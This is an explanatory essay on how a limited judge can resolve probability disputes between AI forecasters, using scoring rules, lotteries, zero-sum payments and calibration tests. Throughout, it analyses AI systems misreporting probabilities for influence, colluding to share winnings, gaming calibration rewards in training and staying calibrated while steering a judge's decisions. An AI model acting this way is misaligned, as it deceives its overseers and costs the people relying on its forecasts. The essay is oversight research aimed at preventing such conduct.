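# How a weak judge can settle disputes between AI systems about probabilities

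## The dispute and what the judge has to work with

A probability forecast states how likely a claim is to be true, and two competent forecasters often give different numbers for the same claim. When both forecasters are AI systems, the person who needs the forecast may understand the question less well than either of them. A weak judge is a person or model that must decide between two probabilities but cannot compute either. The problem draws on earlier research in several fields. Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied how to pay forecasters so that they expect to earn the most by reporting honestly, and economists have studied betting markets and tests for telling experts from charlatans. More recently, AI safety researchers have asked how a limited supervisor can check systems that know more than it does, which they call scalable oversight.

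Suppose two AI systems, the disputants A and B, estimate the probability of the claim that a certain company will file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. A's estimate is 0.7 and B's is 0.4. The judge has no estimate of their own but must still make a decision, perhaps whether to sign a contract that pays only if the company files. The claim's resolution is the moment when its truth becomes known, here 15 March at the latest.

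### How weak the judge is in practice

Asking a good human forecaster to settle the dispute is much less useful to a judge than it was until recently. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Between equally skilled teams, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. A team of all 274 bots still trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but few judges forecast as well as those four.

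Other contests have had similar results. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with people on an index where answering "50 per cent" to everything scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The typical "superforecaster" (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) scores 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026).

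The parity is less exact than those decimals suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, notes that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. An error of a point or two would undo the tie with superforecasters but would not close a six-point gap with ordinary people, who make up most judges. Hiring a team of superforecasters instead would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks for one problem, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

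### What one outcome is worth

Suppose the judge waits to see whether the company files. If it does, the result favours A by a factor of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, because A gave filing a probability of 0.7 and B gave it 0.4. If the company does not file, the result favours B by a factor of 0.6/0.3 = 2, because B gave that outcome a probability of 0.6 and A gave it 0.3. This factor is called the likelihood ratio, and it is the probability one disputant gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave.

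Neither figure is large. If the judge starts with no preference and one of the two numbers is exactly right, a filing raises the chance that A's number is right from 0.5 to 1.75/2.75, or about 0.64. No filing raises the chance that B's number is right from 0.5 to 2/3. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) derive a way of ranking two forecasters from a short list of axioms. For a single event, their formula also gives A a score of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4) = 0.64 after a filing.

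If the judge backs whichever system gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the judge will sometimes pick the wrong one. When A is exactly right, the company still fails to file 30 per cent of the time, and the judge then backs B. When B is exactly right, the company files 40 per cent of the time, and the judge then backs A. Averaged over the two cases, the judge picks the wrong system 35 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin. One outcome would be much stronger evidence if the two probabilities were further apart. If they were 0.99 and 0.01, the likelihood ratio would be 99 whether or not the company filed.

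A judge might instead look at how well calibrated each system is. A forecaster is well calibrated if the claims to which it gives probability *p* come true a fraction *p* of the time. Large groups of forecasters can achieve this. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched the observed rates, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

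However, a judge can't settle a dispute by calibration alone, because two perfectly calibrated systems can disagree about every claim. Suppose 40 of 100 claims turn out to be true. B gives all 100 a probability of 0.4. A gives 0.7 to 40 claims, of which 28 are true, and 0.2 to the other 60, of which 12 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A was right about the 40 claims where it said 0.7 and B said 0.4, because A could tell likely claims from unlikely ones and B could only report the average.

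### Four kinds of disputed probability

What the judge can hope to observe depends on what the 0.7 and the 0.4 are about.

The share filing is a future event. *FutureEval Spring Results* includes almost the same question among those that 173 bots faced in early 2026: whether OpenAI would file a registration statement before 15 March. The judge learns the answer, yes or no, on a known date. That date can be far away, as in Harford's example of whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030.

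Some probabilities are frequencies in a process that the judge can rerun. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game similar to *Civilization*, in this way. A researcher can load a saved game, play it forward many times and count how often one side wins. That side has a true probability of winning that is neither 0 nor 1, and a hundred runs will usually estimate it to within about ten percentage points.

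Other questions have a fixed answer that nobody has worked out. For example, a large program either has a flaw that lets an intruder in or it doesn't. Chance plays no part, and A's probability of 0.7 reflects how far A has got with the analysis. Someone who finished the analysis would say 0 or 1, so A and B are both wrong in a sense, and the useful question is which has drawn the better conclusion from an incomplete search.

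Finally, some claims will never resolve. Alexander's example is whether electing the Democrats harms the economy. We can't observe how the economy would have done in the same year with the other party in power. Even a full record of what followed wouldn't settle the question, since a bad economy may itself have decided the election.

A claim can move from one of these kinds to another. In *Freeciv*, a researcher can change exactly one thing in a saved game and replay it, which turns a causal question that could never be resolved in the real world into a question about a frequency. A conditional claim, which gives the probability of one event given that another has occurred, resolves like any claim about a future event if the condition is met, and never resolves if it isn't.

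### What the judge has, and what the judge must decide

The judge knows little but has other resources. It can reward the AI systems with money, through the reward signal used in training, or by continuing to use them. It may also see some outcomes, even if not the one in dispute. And it can usually get trusted answers to a few small questions, such as whether a quotation appears in a document or whether one line of a calculation follows from the line before. Theorists of debate call the source of these answers an oracle, though in practice it is usually human judgement.

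The judge can get more out of those few answers by choosing what to check at random. Suppose A supports its 0.7 with an argument of twenty steps, one of them false, and the judge can check only one. A check that A can predict is useless, but a random one catches the false step one time in twenty. If A gains an amount *g* when the false step goes unnoticed and pays a fine *L* when it is caught, cheating loses money on average whenever *L*/20 exceeds 19*g*/20, that is, whenever the fine is more than nineteen times the gain. This assumes the judge can tell that the step is false by looking at it alone, which a clever arguer will try to prevent.

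The judge can also use the rivalry between the systems. If A gains only when B loses, B has a reason to find the false step and point it out, so the judge no longer has to search at random. Debate protocols depend on this incentive. In these protocols, two systems break a claim into parts small enough for the judge to check as they argue. The incentive fails if the systems collude, meaning that they coordinate in a way that benefits both but makes the judge less accurate.

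"Settling the dispute" can mean any of three tasks, and how the judge should use these resources depends on which it is. One is to say which AI is closer to the truth. Kavaler and Smorodinsky stress that the closer forecaster can still be wrong. If a fair coin decides whether it rains, a forecaster who always says 60 per cent is better than one who always says 10 per cent, but neither is right. Still, a comparison is often all that a judge can get. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were whether the sun would rise, so a score means little until somebody else has answered the same questions.

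Choosing a number to act on is harder, and the right number need not lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose both systems started from 0.2, the usual rate for such companies, and each then found separate, independent evidence. In odds, 0.2 is 1 to 4. A's evidence must have multiplied those odds by 9.33 to reach 0.7, and B's must have multiplied them by 2.67 to reach 0.4. A judge who could combine the evidence would multiply the starting odds by both factors and get about 6.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. This is higher than either estimate because each system found different reasons to think a filing more likely than usual. Averaging the estimates to 0.55 would not add those reasons together.

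The judge can also decline to rule, which does no harm when both forecasts lead to the same decision. Suppose the contract pays 100 if the company files. At a price of 30, the judge should sign either way, since the expected payout is 70 by A's forecast and 40 by B's. At a price of 80, the judge should refuse either way. The dispute affects the decision only when the price is between 40 and 70, so it is only worth resolving then.

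### Honest disagreement and misreporting

A and B may differ because they know different things. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts about American politics from three commercial systems side by side. Mantic produced its forecasts on 16 June, while those from FutureSearch span 7 to 27 July, so any gap between them may be partly due to timing. Systems also search differently. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested eight forecasting systems, five of which search once and forecast from only five passages, and found that a single fake news article can change such systems' forecasts. A system that believes a fake article misleads the judge even though it reports its belief honestly.

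They may also start from different priors, the probabilities they held before seeing the evidence. If A starts at 0.5 and B at 0.22, the same evidence, read in the same way, takes A to 0.7 and B to 0.4.

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people who share a prior and update by Bayes' rule cannot hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

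The theorem suggests an easy experiment in which the judge shows A and B each other's probabilities and lets them revise. If the gap survives many rounds, their priors differ, their reasoning is imperfect, or at least one of them is not being candid. The judge cannot tell which from the experiment alone. Agreement also doesn't mean that the systems have pooled what they know. Suppose A sees one fair coin toss and B sees another, and the judge asks both for the probability that the coins match. Both will keep saying 0.5, even though their two observations together would settle the question.

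Two systems can also share a mistake. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) cites a result by the economists Lahiri and Sheng that the spread among forecasters does not capture all the uncertainty from future shocks that would affect every forecast. It also warns against treating advisers that run on the same underlying model as if they were independently trained. If A and B had both said 0.7, the judge would have had no dispute to settle but might not have been any better informed.

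Unlike any of this, a misreport is a stated probability that differs from what the system believes, given to gain something. Suppose A knows that the judge averages the two forecasts and that B will say 0.4. A believes 0.55 and wants the judge to believe it too. An honest report would bring the judge to 0.475, so A says 0.7, which makes the average 0.55. From outside, this dispute is identical to the honest one.

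### Three tests for a procedure

A judge cannot detect a misreport from the numbers alone, so it has to choose a procedure based on the behaviour the procedure rewards. The judge needs to consider what a system gains by misreporting, what resources the check requires from the judge, and what the judge must assume about the systems.

The simplest procedure is to wait for the outcome and give a prize to whichever system put more probability on it. Suppose B has already reported 0.4 and A believes 0.45. If A reports 0.45, it wins only if the company files, which A thinks has a 45 per cent chance. If A reports 0.39 instead, it wins if the company does not file, which A thinks has a 55 per cent chance. Misreporting therefore raises A's estimated chance of winning by ten percentage points, and A ends up reporting a lower probability than B despite believing a higher one. The procedure takes the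 judge almost no effort, but the judge must wait until 15 March and cannot use it for a claim that never resolves. The judge must also assume that both systems want the prize and have not agreed to share it. A gains from misreporting because the prize depends only on which system put more probability on the outcome. A proper scoring rule removes this gain by making a system's expected payment highest when it reports what it believes.

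## Paying both systems for accuracy once the outcome is known

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and an outcome into a payment. A proper rule is strictly proper if every report other than the honest one earns less on average. Some natural formulas are not proper at all. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) gives the simplest example, a rule that pays in proportion to the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. If A honestly reports 0.7 under that rule, it receives 70 if the company files and 30 if it doesn't, for an expected payment of 58. If A claims certainty instead, it has a 0.7 probability of receiving 100, for an expected payment of 70.

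The two best-known proper rules date from the early 1950s. Both score a report *q* against an outcome *x*, which is 1 if the company files and 0 if it does not. The Brier score imposes a penalty equal to the squared distance (*q* − *x*)², and a judge who wants to pay positive amounts can pay 1 minus the penalty. The log score pays ln *q* if the company files and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not.

A line of algebra shows why the Brier score is proper. A system that believes *p* and reports *q* expects a penalty of

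*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the system can't change it. Under the log score, the penalty for misreporting is *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), which is also zero only when *q* = *p*.

For the dispute between A and B, the two rules give these results:

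| | Company files | Company does not file |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.7), Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| B (0.4), Brier penalty | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| A (0.7), log score | −0.357 | −1.204 |
| B (0.4), log score | −0.916 | −0.511 |

If there is a filing, A's log score is 0.560 higher than B's, which is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 1.75. If there is no filing, B leads by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Under the Brier score, the leads are 0.27 and 0.33. If both systems are honest, each expects to beat the other by 0.09 under the Brier score, which is the square of the 0.3 difference between their reports.

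The rules differ most near 0 and 1. A Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the log penalty is infinite when a system reports 0 for something that then happens. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, consider the log score less attractive for contracts for that reason. Proper rules can also disagree about which forecast is closer to the true probability. In an example from Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, the true probability is 0.7 and the reports are 0.9 and 0.51. The Brier score gives 0.51 the better expected score, while another proper rule, the spherical score, gives it to 0.9. So the judge has to choose the rule before seeing the reports.

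### A small misreport costs very little

Suppose the judge pays 100 times the Brier score. A misreport of 0.3 then lowers the system's expected payment by 9, a misreport of 0.05 lowers it by 0.25, and a misreport of 0.01 lowers it by only 0.01. Small misreports are penalized little under any smooth rule, because the expected payment peaks at the honest report and a smooth curve is flat at its peak. For unlikely events, the log score penalizes them more than the Brier score does. When the report *q* is close to the system's belief *p*, the expected log penalty is roughly (*q* − *p*)² divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is about ten times the Brier penalty at a belief of 0.05.

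If the reward for accuracy is too small, a system may not do the work needed to be accurate. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) study a similar problem, in which a verifier pays computationally powerful "provers" for answers that it can't work out itself. They measure a protocol by its utility gap, the payment that provers lose by leading the verifier to a wrong answer, and note that a prover may return a default answer if the gap is small. In the share-filing case, the default might be the usual rate of 0.2. Suppose that proper research would move a system's estimate to either 0 or 0.4, with equal chances. The research improves the expected Brier score by 0.2² = 0.04, or 4 at a scale of 100. A system that has to spend more than 4 on the research will skip it and report 0.2.

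The incentive becomes weaker still if a system cares about the judge's conclusion. Suppose A gains λ for each unit by which it raises the judge's number, the judge adopts A's report, and the judge multiplies the score by *b*. Apart from terms A can't affect, its expected payoff is λ*q* − *b*(*q* − *p*)². Setting the derivative to zero gives A's best report:

*q* = *p* + λ/(2*b*), up to a maximum of 1.

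If λ is 20 and *b* is 100, A reports a probability 0.10 higher than it believes. If it believes 0.6, it will report 0.7, gaining 2 from its influence and losing 1 in expected score.

To keep the distortion within a limit *d*, the judge needs *b* to be at least λ/(2*d*). For a limit of one percentage point and the same stake, *b* must be at least 1,000. If the judge pays 1,000 × (1 − penalty), an honest A that believes the probability is 0.7 expects to collect 790 for advice about a contract that pays only 100. The judge can recover the expected payment by charging a fixed entry fee, which doesn't change A's incentives. With a fee of 790, A would gain 120 if the company files and lose 280 if it doesn't. A must be able to cover that loss, so the judge needs a deposit or another way to make A pay.

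Decisions with a threshold are even easier to influence. If the contract costs 55, the judge should sign only when the probability exceeds 0.55. A system that believes 0.50 can get the judge to sign by reporting just over 0.55, which lowers the system's expected payment by about 0.25 when *b* is 100. Anyone who stands to gain more than that from the signature has a reason to make the system misreport. All these calculations also assume that the judge's decision doesn't change whether the company files.

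### Prizes for the better score

Giving a single prize to whichever system has the better score removes the incentive for honesty that a proper rule creates. With only one event, every proper rule gives the better score to the system that put more probability on what happened, so the contest is the same as the simple prize described earlier. A system that believes the probability is 0.45 still does best to report just under its rival's 0.40.

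A contestant usually has to guess its rival's report. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who receive a proper score but also care about beating each other. They found that these forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. Well-calibrated forecasters then look overconfident to a judge who takes their reports at face value. A judge who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it, but the amount depends on how much weight each AI system puts on winning, which a weak judge is unlikely to know.

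If both contestants exaggerate, their reports can become almost useless to the judge. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) analyses a contest in which one forecaster knows the true probability and the other knows nothing. Suppose the true probability is 0.3. In equilibrium, where neither forecaster can do better by changing strategy alone, the informed one reports 0 and the ignorant one picks 0 or 1 at random. The informed forecaster wins 60 per cent of the time, but the judge receives one extreme report and one random one, neither of them close to 0.3.

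Adding events does not always help. Monroe and colleagues also consider a forecaster who knows that each event has a 90 per cent chance of a particular outcome, while all her rivals report about 50 per cent. Over 32 or more events, she improves her chance of winning by reporting 70 per cent each time. This lowers her expected score but makes it less variable, which protects her lead. Monroe and colleagues find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both believe they can win and are unsure enough about each other's reports.

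Contestants think this way in practice. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball results, who modelled the games, then modelled what the other entrants would submit, and chose the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

They also prove that no prize rule without randomness can make honesty strictly best. Given B's report, each report A could make leads to one of four results: A wins whatever happens, wins only if the company files, wins only if it doesn't, or never wins. Since A has infinitely many possible reports, many must lead to the same result, so A can't always strictly prefer the true one.

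Their solution, first published in 2018, is a lottery. With two contestants, each starts with a 50 per cent chance of the prize, and the judge adjusts this by half the difference between their Brier scores. If the company files, A's chance rises to 63.5 per cent, and if it does not, A's chance falls to 33.5 per cent. The chance of winning is now a proper score, so each system does best by reporting what it believes. The system that believes the probability is 0.45, and whose rival reports 0.40, has a 50.1 per cent chance of winning if it reports 0.45 and a 49.9 per cent chance if it reports 0.39.

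The lottery encourages honest reports, but it barely favours the better forecaster. If A's 0.7 is exactly right, A wins the lottery 54.5 per cent of the time, whereas it would win an ordinary prize 70 per cent of the time if both systems reported honestly. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no truthful competition between two forecasters over one event can favour the better one more strongly. For many independent events, they propose running one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries.

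Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no meaningful competition that had adopted the lottery, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random. They propose scoring each forecaster against the best combination of the other forecasters' predictions, which is less noisy than the outcomes. This method needs many forecasters, because with only A and B the judge would be scoring A against an adjusted version of B's forecast. For a single dispute, a judge who can afford to pay both systems should drop the prize and pay each its score.

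### Collusion and the zero-sum score

When each system is paid separately, honest reporting is best for each one acting alone, but the two can do better by coordinating their reports. If A reports 0.7 and B reports 0.4, their Brier penalties add up to 0.45 if the company files and 0.65 if it does not. If both report the average, 0.55, the totals are 0.405 and 0.605. Coordinating lowers their combined penalty by 0.045 in either case, even though they know nothing more about the company.

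A does worse than before if the company files, and B does worse if it doesn't, so they need a side deal. B pays A 0.135 after a filing, and A pays B 0.165 if there is no filing. Each then ends up 0.0225 better off than if both had been honest, whether or not the company files.

Chun and Shachter prove that two or more forecasters who disagree about a yes-or-no event can do this under any strictly proper scoring rule. With the log score, A and B would both report about 0.555 and gain 0.095 together. With the Brier score, the gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so forecasters who believe 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much as those who believe 0.4 and 0.6. An intermediary that collects the forecasters' reports, such as a web portal, could submit the average for both and keep the surplus without their knowing.

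When the systems submit a shared report, the judge loses information as well as the extra payment. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, point out that the judge no longer learns that the forecasters disagreed, can't give more weight to the one it trusts more, and can't keep track of who is accurate. The judge also can't recover the original beliefs from the shared report. A and B would profit from any shared report between about 0.526 and 0.570, and a shared 0.55 could also come from systems that believe 0.5 and 0.6.

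With two systems, a simple remedy is to pay each its own score minus its rival's. This score is zero-sum, so the systems can't increase their total payment by coordinating their reports. A gains 0.27 from B if the company files, and B gains 0.33 from A if it doesn't. A can't affect B's score, so subtracting it leaves honesty as A's best policy. Each system still has a reason to take part, because by its own estimate, its average gain from the other is 0.09. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the general version, which compares each forecaster's score with the average of the others'.

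Adding a third system brings the problem back. Chun and Shachter show that under the general version, any group of two or more forecasters that doesn't include everyone can still profit by coordinating, this time at the expense of those left out. Neyman and Roughgarden found a payment formula that prevents guaranteed gains of this kind for any number of forecasters. Under their formula, a group's total payment depends only on the average of its reports, and changing that average loses the group money in at least one outcome. But the group can still raise its expected total. For example, if three or more forecasters all believe the probability is 0.5, each expects to earn more if they all report 1.

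Edwards proposes instead that the judge collect the reports, pair the forecasters at random and apply the zero-sum score within each pair. The proof covers only each forecaster's own expected score. If A and B can share their winnings, they can average their reports as before. They lose nothing in total when paired with each other and gain 0.045 when paired with outsiders, which happens two times in three if there are four forecasters. The judge is therefore safer with two rivals than with a panel whose members may have secretly agreed to share winnings.

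Even two rivals are safe only if they have no shared interest outside the contest. Suppose one company owns both A and B and earns 20 for each unit by which it raises the average of their reports. If the judge pays each system separately, with *b* = 100, misreporting lowers the systems' scores, so the company does best by adding only 0.05 to both reports. Under the zero-sum score, whatever A loses goes to B, so the company loses nothing by misreporting. It can have both systems report 1, which raises the average from 0.55 to 1 and earns it 9. Independent systems would find such a deal hard to keep, since A could expect to take 9 from B by going back to 0.7 while B still reported 1. Common ownership removes that incentive. To tell which payment scheme is safer, the judge needs to know who owns the systems and what else their owners want.

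### A contract that only an informed system should accept

The judge may also want to know whether either system has any real knowledge of the question. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, try to make ignorant forecasters turn the job down. Each system may accept or refuse a contract that pays its Brier score minus its rival's, plus a small bonus ε. If the true probability is *p*, a system that reports *q* against a rival's *r* expects

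(*r* − *p*)² − (*q* − *p*)² + ε.

An informed system reports *q* = *p*, which makes the middle term zero. Its expected payoff is then at least ε whatever its rival does, so it accepts.

An ignorant system can't be sure of this. Suppose it thinks the true probability could be either 0.4 or 0.7, and it judges the contract by the worst case. The worst case is a rival that knows the truth, because the first term is then zero. The ignorant system's safest report is 0.55, which misses by 0.15 either way and brings a penalty of 0.0225. If ε is smaller than that, the system expects a loss in the worst case and refuses the contract. Picking a report at random doesn't help, because the penalty is a squared distance and spreading the reports out increases its average. Barreras and Riascos set ε at half the squared gap between two plausible forecasts, which is too high, because a report midway between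 them would then make money. The argument works for any ε below a quarter of the squared gap.

The contract depends heavily on its assumptions. To set ε, the judge has to know which forecasts the ignorant system considers plausible, although Barreras and Riascos suggest asking it for two of them. The ignorant system also has to be extremely cautious. Otherwise, if it thinks its rival is probably just as ignorant, it may expect a net gain of about ε and so accept the contract.

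Barreras and Riascos acknowledge a more serious failure, in which two ignorant systems give the same forecast, their scores cancel out, and both collect ε. This can happen without any communication, since two systems built on the same model might both report the usual rate of 0.2. The judge would then pay twice for a number it could have looked up, and might take the systems' agreement as confirmation.

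### Training language models on their scores

For AI systems, the payment can be the reward used in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a high reward. The usual reward for reasoning problems is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and training does not encourage the model to express doubt.

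In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a Brier score to this reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one of the two paragraphs the model needed from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that it often couldn't be sure of its answer. The model reasoned, gave an answer and then stated its confidence *q* that the answer was correct. Its reward was *x* − (*q* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

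They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

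The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. In a separate run on mathematics problems, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10, although a second model trained only to estimate confidence did equally well. The reward mattered more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on correctness to analyse its own uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

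On unfamiliar datasets, stated confidence and accuracy were still about 21 percentage points apart, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be correct. A judge can't assume that a system trained this way on questions about other subjects will be well calibrated about share filings.

The two parts of the reward also have to be weighted correctly. Suppose the model's best answer is correct with probability *p* and the model states *p* as its confidence. Its expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is higher for better answers. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward is *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is between zero and one half. The model would then do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of zero, for a reward of zero. An unbounded log score creates the same incentive.

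Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models do learn this trick, which they called "confidence reward hacking". They trained a three-billion-parameter model on several datasets. When the reward was the Brier or log score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. On the hardest questions in a HotpotQA variant, accuracy was 21.0 per cent after training on correctness alone, 20.3 per cent with the single-weight Brier term that Damani and colleagues used, and 9.6 per cent with a double-weight term. The double weight also cut accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics dataset but had little effect on another, so a flawed reward does not always lead to hacking. *RL-ARC* (2026), a newer method that also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, still combines correctness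 with the Brier score.

This trick works because the model chooses the answer that its confidence refers to. In the dispute between A and B, the judge has fixed the claim, so neither system can switch to one that is certainly false. If a judge lets systems choose which claims to forecast, they can use the same trick.

When the claim is fixed, a trainer can use the Brier score alone. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, using a 14-billion-parameter model and questions about real events. When the model failed to give a valid probability, one version of their reward imposed the maximum penalty of 1. The other imposed 0.25, the same penalty as for a forecast of 0.5, so the model could never expect to gain by not answering.

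According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, one 14-billion-parameter model trained on proper scores matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes improves Brier scores by 5 to 10 per cent. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on live questions as they resolve. Its developers trained an agent for eight consecutive days, tested each day's version on the same 500 questions and found that the predictions improved.

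Each real event happens only once, so its outcome is a noisy training signal. If the true probability of a filing is 0.7 and the company files, a forecast of 0.95 incurs a penalty of 0.0025, while the correct forecast incurs 0.09. This luck averages out over many different events, but a model trained repeatedly on the same ones can learn to justify whatever happened. The survey warns of this kind of reasoning, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* reports a risk that forecasts drift towards 0 or 100 per cent after enough passes through the data. That paper recommends countermeasures such as stopping training early.

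## Judging the two systems by a record of past forecasts

A single outcome shifts the odds between A's 0.7 and B's 0.4 by a factor of only 1.75 or 2. If both systems have also forecast many earlier claims, the factors from those claims multiply, and the judge may be able to decide which system to trust before the company files or fails to file. The judge doesn't have to pay either system but does need to know how the earlier claims turned out.

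A system can pass a calibration test even if its forecasts use no information about the claims, so checking each system's calibration separately against the record is not enough to judge between them.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

If an adversary controls the outcomes and can predict each forecast, it can discredit a forecaster by making the event happen whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and preventing it otherwise. Every forecast will then be off by at least 0.5. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random, using only past forecasts and outcomes, can bring its calibration error close to zero whatever the adversary does.

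Their later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a short proof. Suppose the adversary had to reveal its method in advance, including any probabilities it uses. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of each event and report it rounded to the nearest 1/*k*, for an expected calibration score of at most about 1/*k*. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that, in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, learning the opponent's randomised strategy in advance gives no advantage. So some randomised forecasting method must do just as well without that information.

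A cleverer test doesn't solve the problem. Alvaro Sandroni considered tests that reach a verdict in finite time and, at least 95 per cent of the time, pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. He proved that an ignorant forecaster can also pass any such test at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the outcomes. Foster and Vohra note that keeping the test secret doesn't help either, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones. Shmaya extended Sandroni's result to essentially any test that uses only the forecasts made along the way and the outcomes.

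*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example in which the judge compares a forecaster with a fixed benchmark that gives each of ten events a probability of 0.5. The forecaster passes if it gave the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and the benchmark gives each a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible and give each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. It beats the benchmark unless that sequence occurs, so it passes 99.9 per cent of the time.

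The judge could demand that the forecaster beat the benchmark by 20 to 1. This would stop the trick, but it would also fail an honest forecaster whenever the true probabilities were close to 0.5.

Two approaches avoid the impossibility, but neither helps a weak judge much. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing and that rarely rejects a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. Any test that rarely rejects the truth can be manipulated if it has a finite deadline, so theirs can't guarantee a verdict by any fixed date. Pomatto instead restricts what forecasters may say. If the judge knows, for example, that all the events have the same unknown probability, a forecaster must commit to one number and can't tailor its forecasts to particular sequences. But the weak judge in this dispute doesn't know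 that much about share filings.

### What a calibrated system can still hide

A system that knows the true probabilities can pass a calibration test without reporting them. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) work out how far its forecasts can depart from the truth. In their model, the judge acts on the forecasts while they remain calibrated and imposes a heavy penalty when they don't. If the process being forecast has stable statistical behaviour over time, the system can blend its honest forecasts in any proportions, as long as it reports the correct average for each blend. It can't make its forecasts more extreme than the truth. Mathematicians call the result a mean-preserving contraction of the honest forecasts.

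In one of their examples, the chance of rain is 80 per cent after a wet day and 20 per cent after a dry one, and wet and dry days are equally common. The forecaster can say 60 per cent after two-thirds of wet days and one-third of dry days, and 40 per cent after the rest. It will rain on 60 per cent of the days with a forecast of 60 per cent and on 40 per cent of the days with a forecast of 40 per cent, so the forecaster passes.

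The same method can cost the judge money. Suppose the judge considers contracts on 100 companies, each costing 55 and paying 100 if the company files, and signs whenever A's forecast is at least 0.55. A knows that 50 of the companies have a 0.7 chance of filing and 50 have a 0.3 chance, and A earns a commission on each signature. If A is honest, the judge signs 50 contracts and expects a total profit of 750. If A instead reports 0.55 for the 50 likely companies and 30 of the unlikely ones, the judge signs 80 contracts. On average, 44 of those 80 companies will file, which is 55 per cent, so A remains perfectly calibrated and collects 80 commissions, while the judge's expected profit falls to zero.

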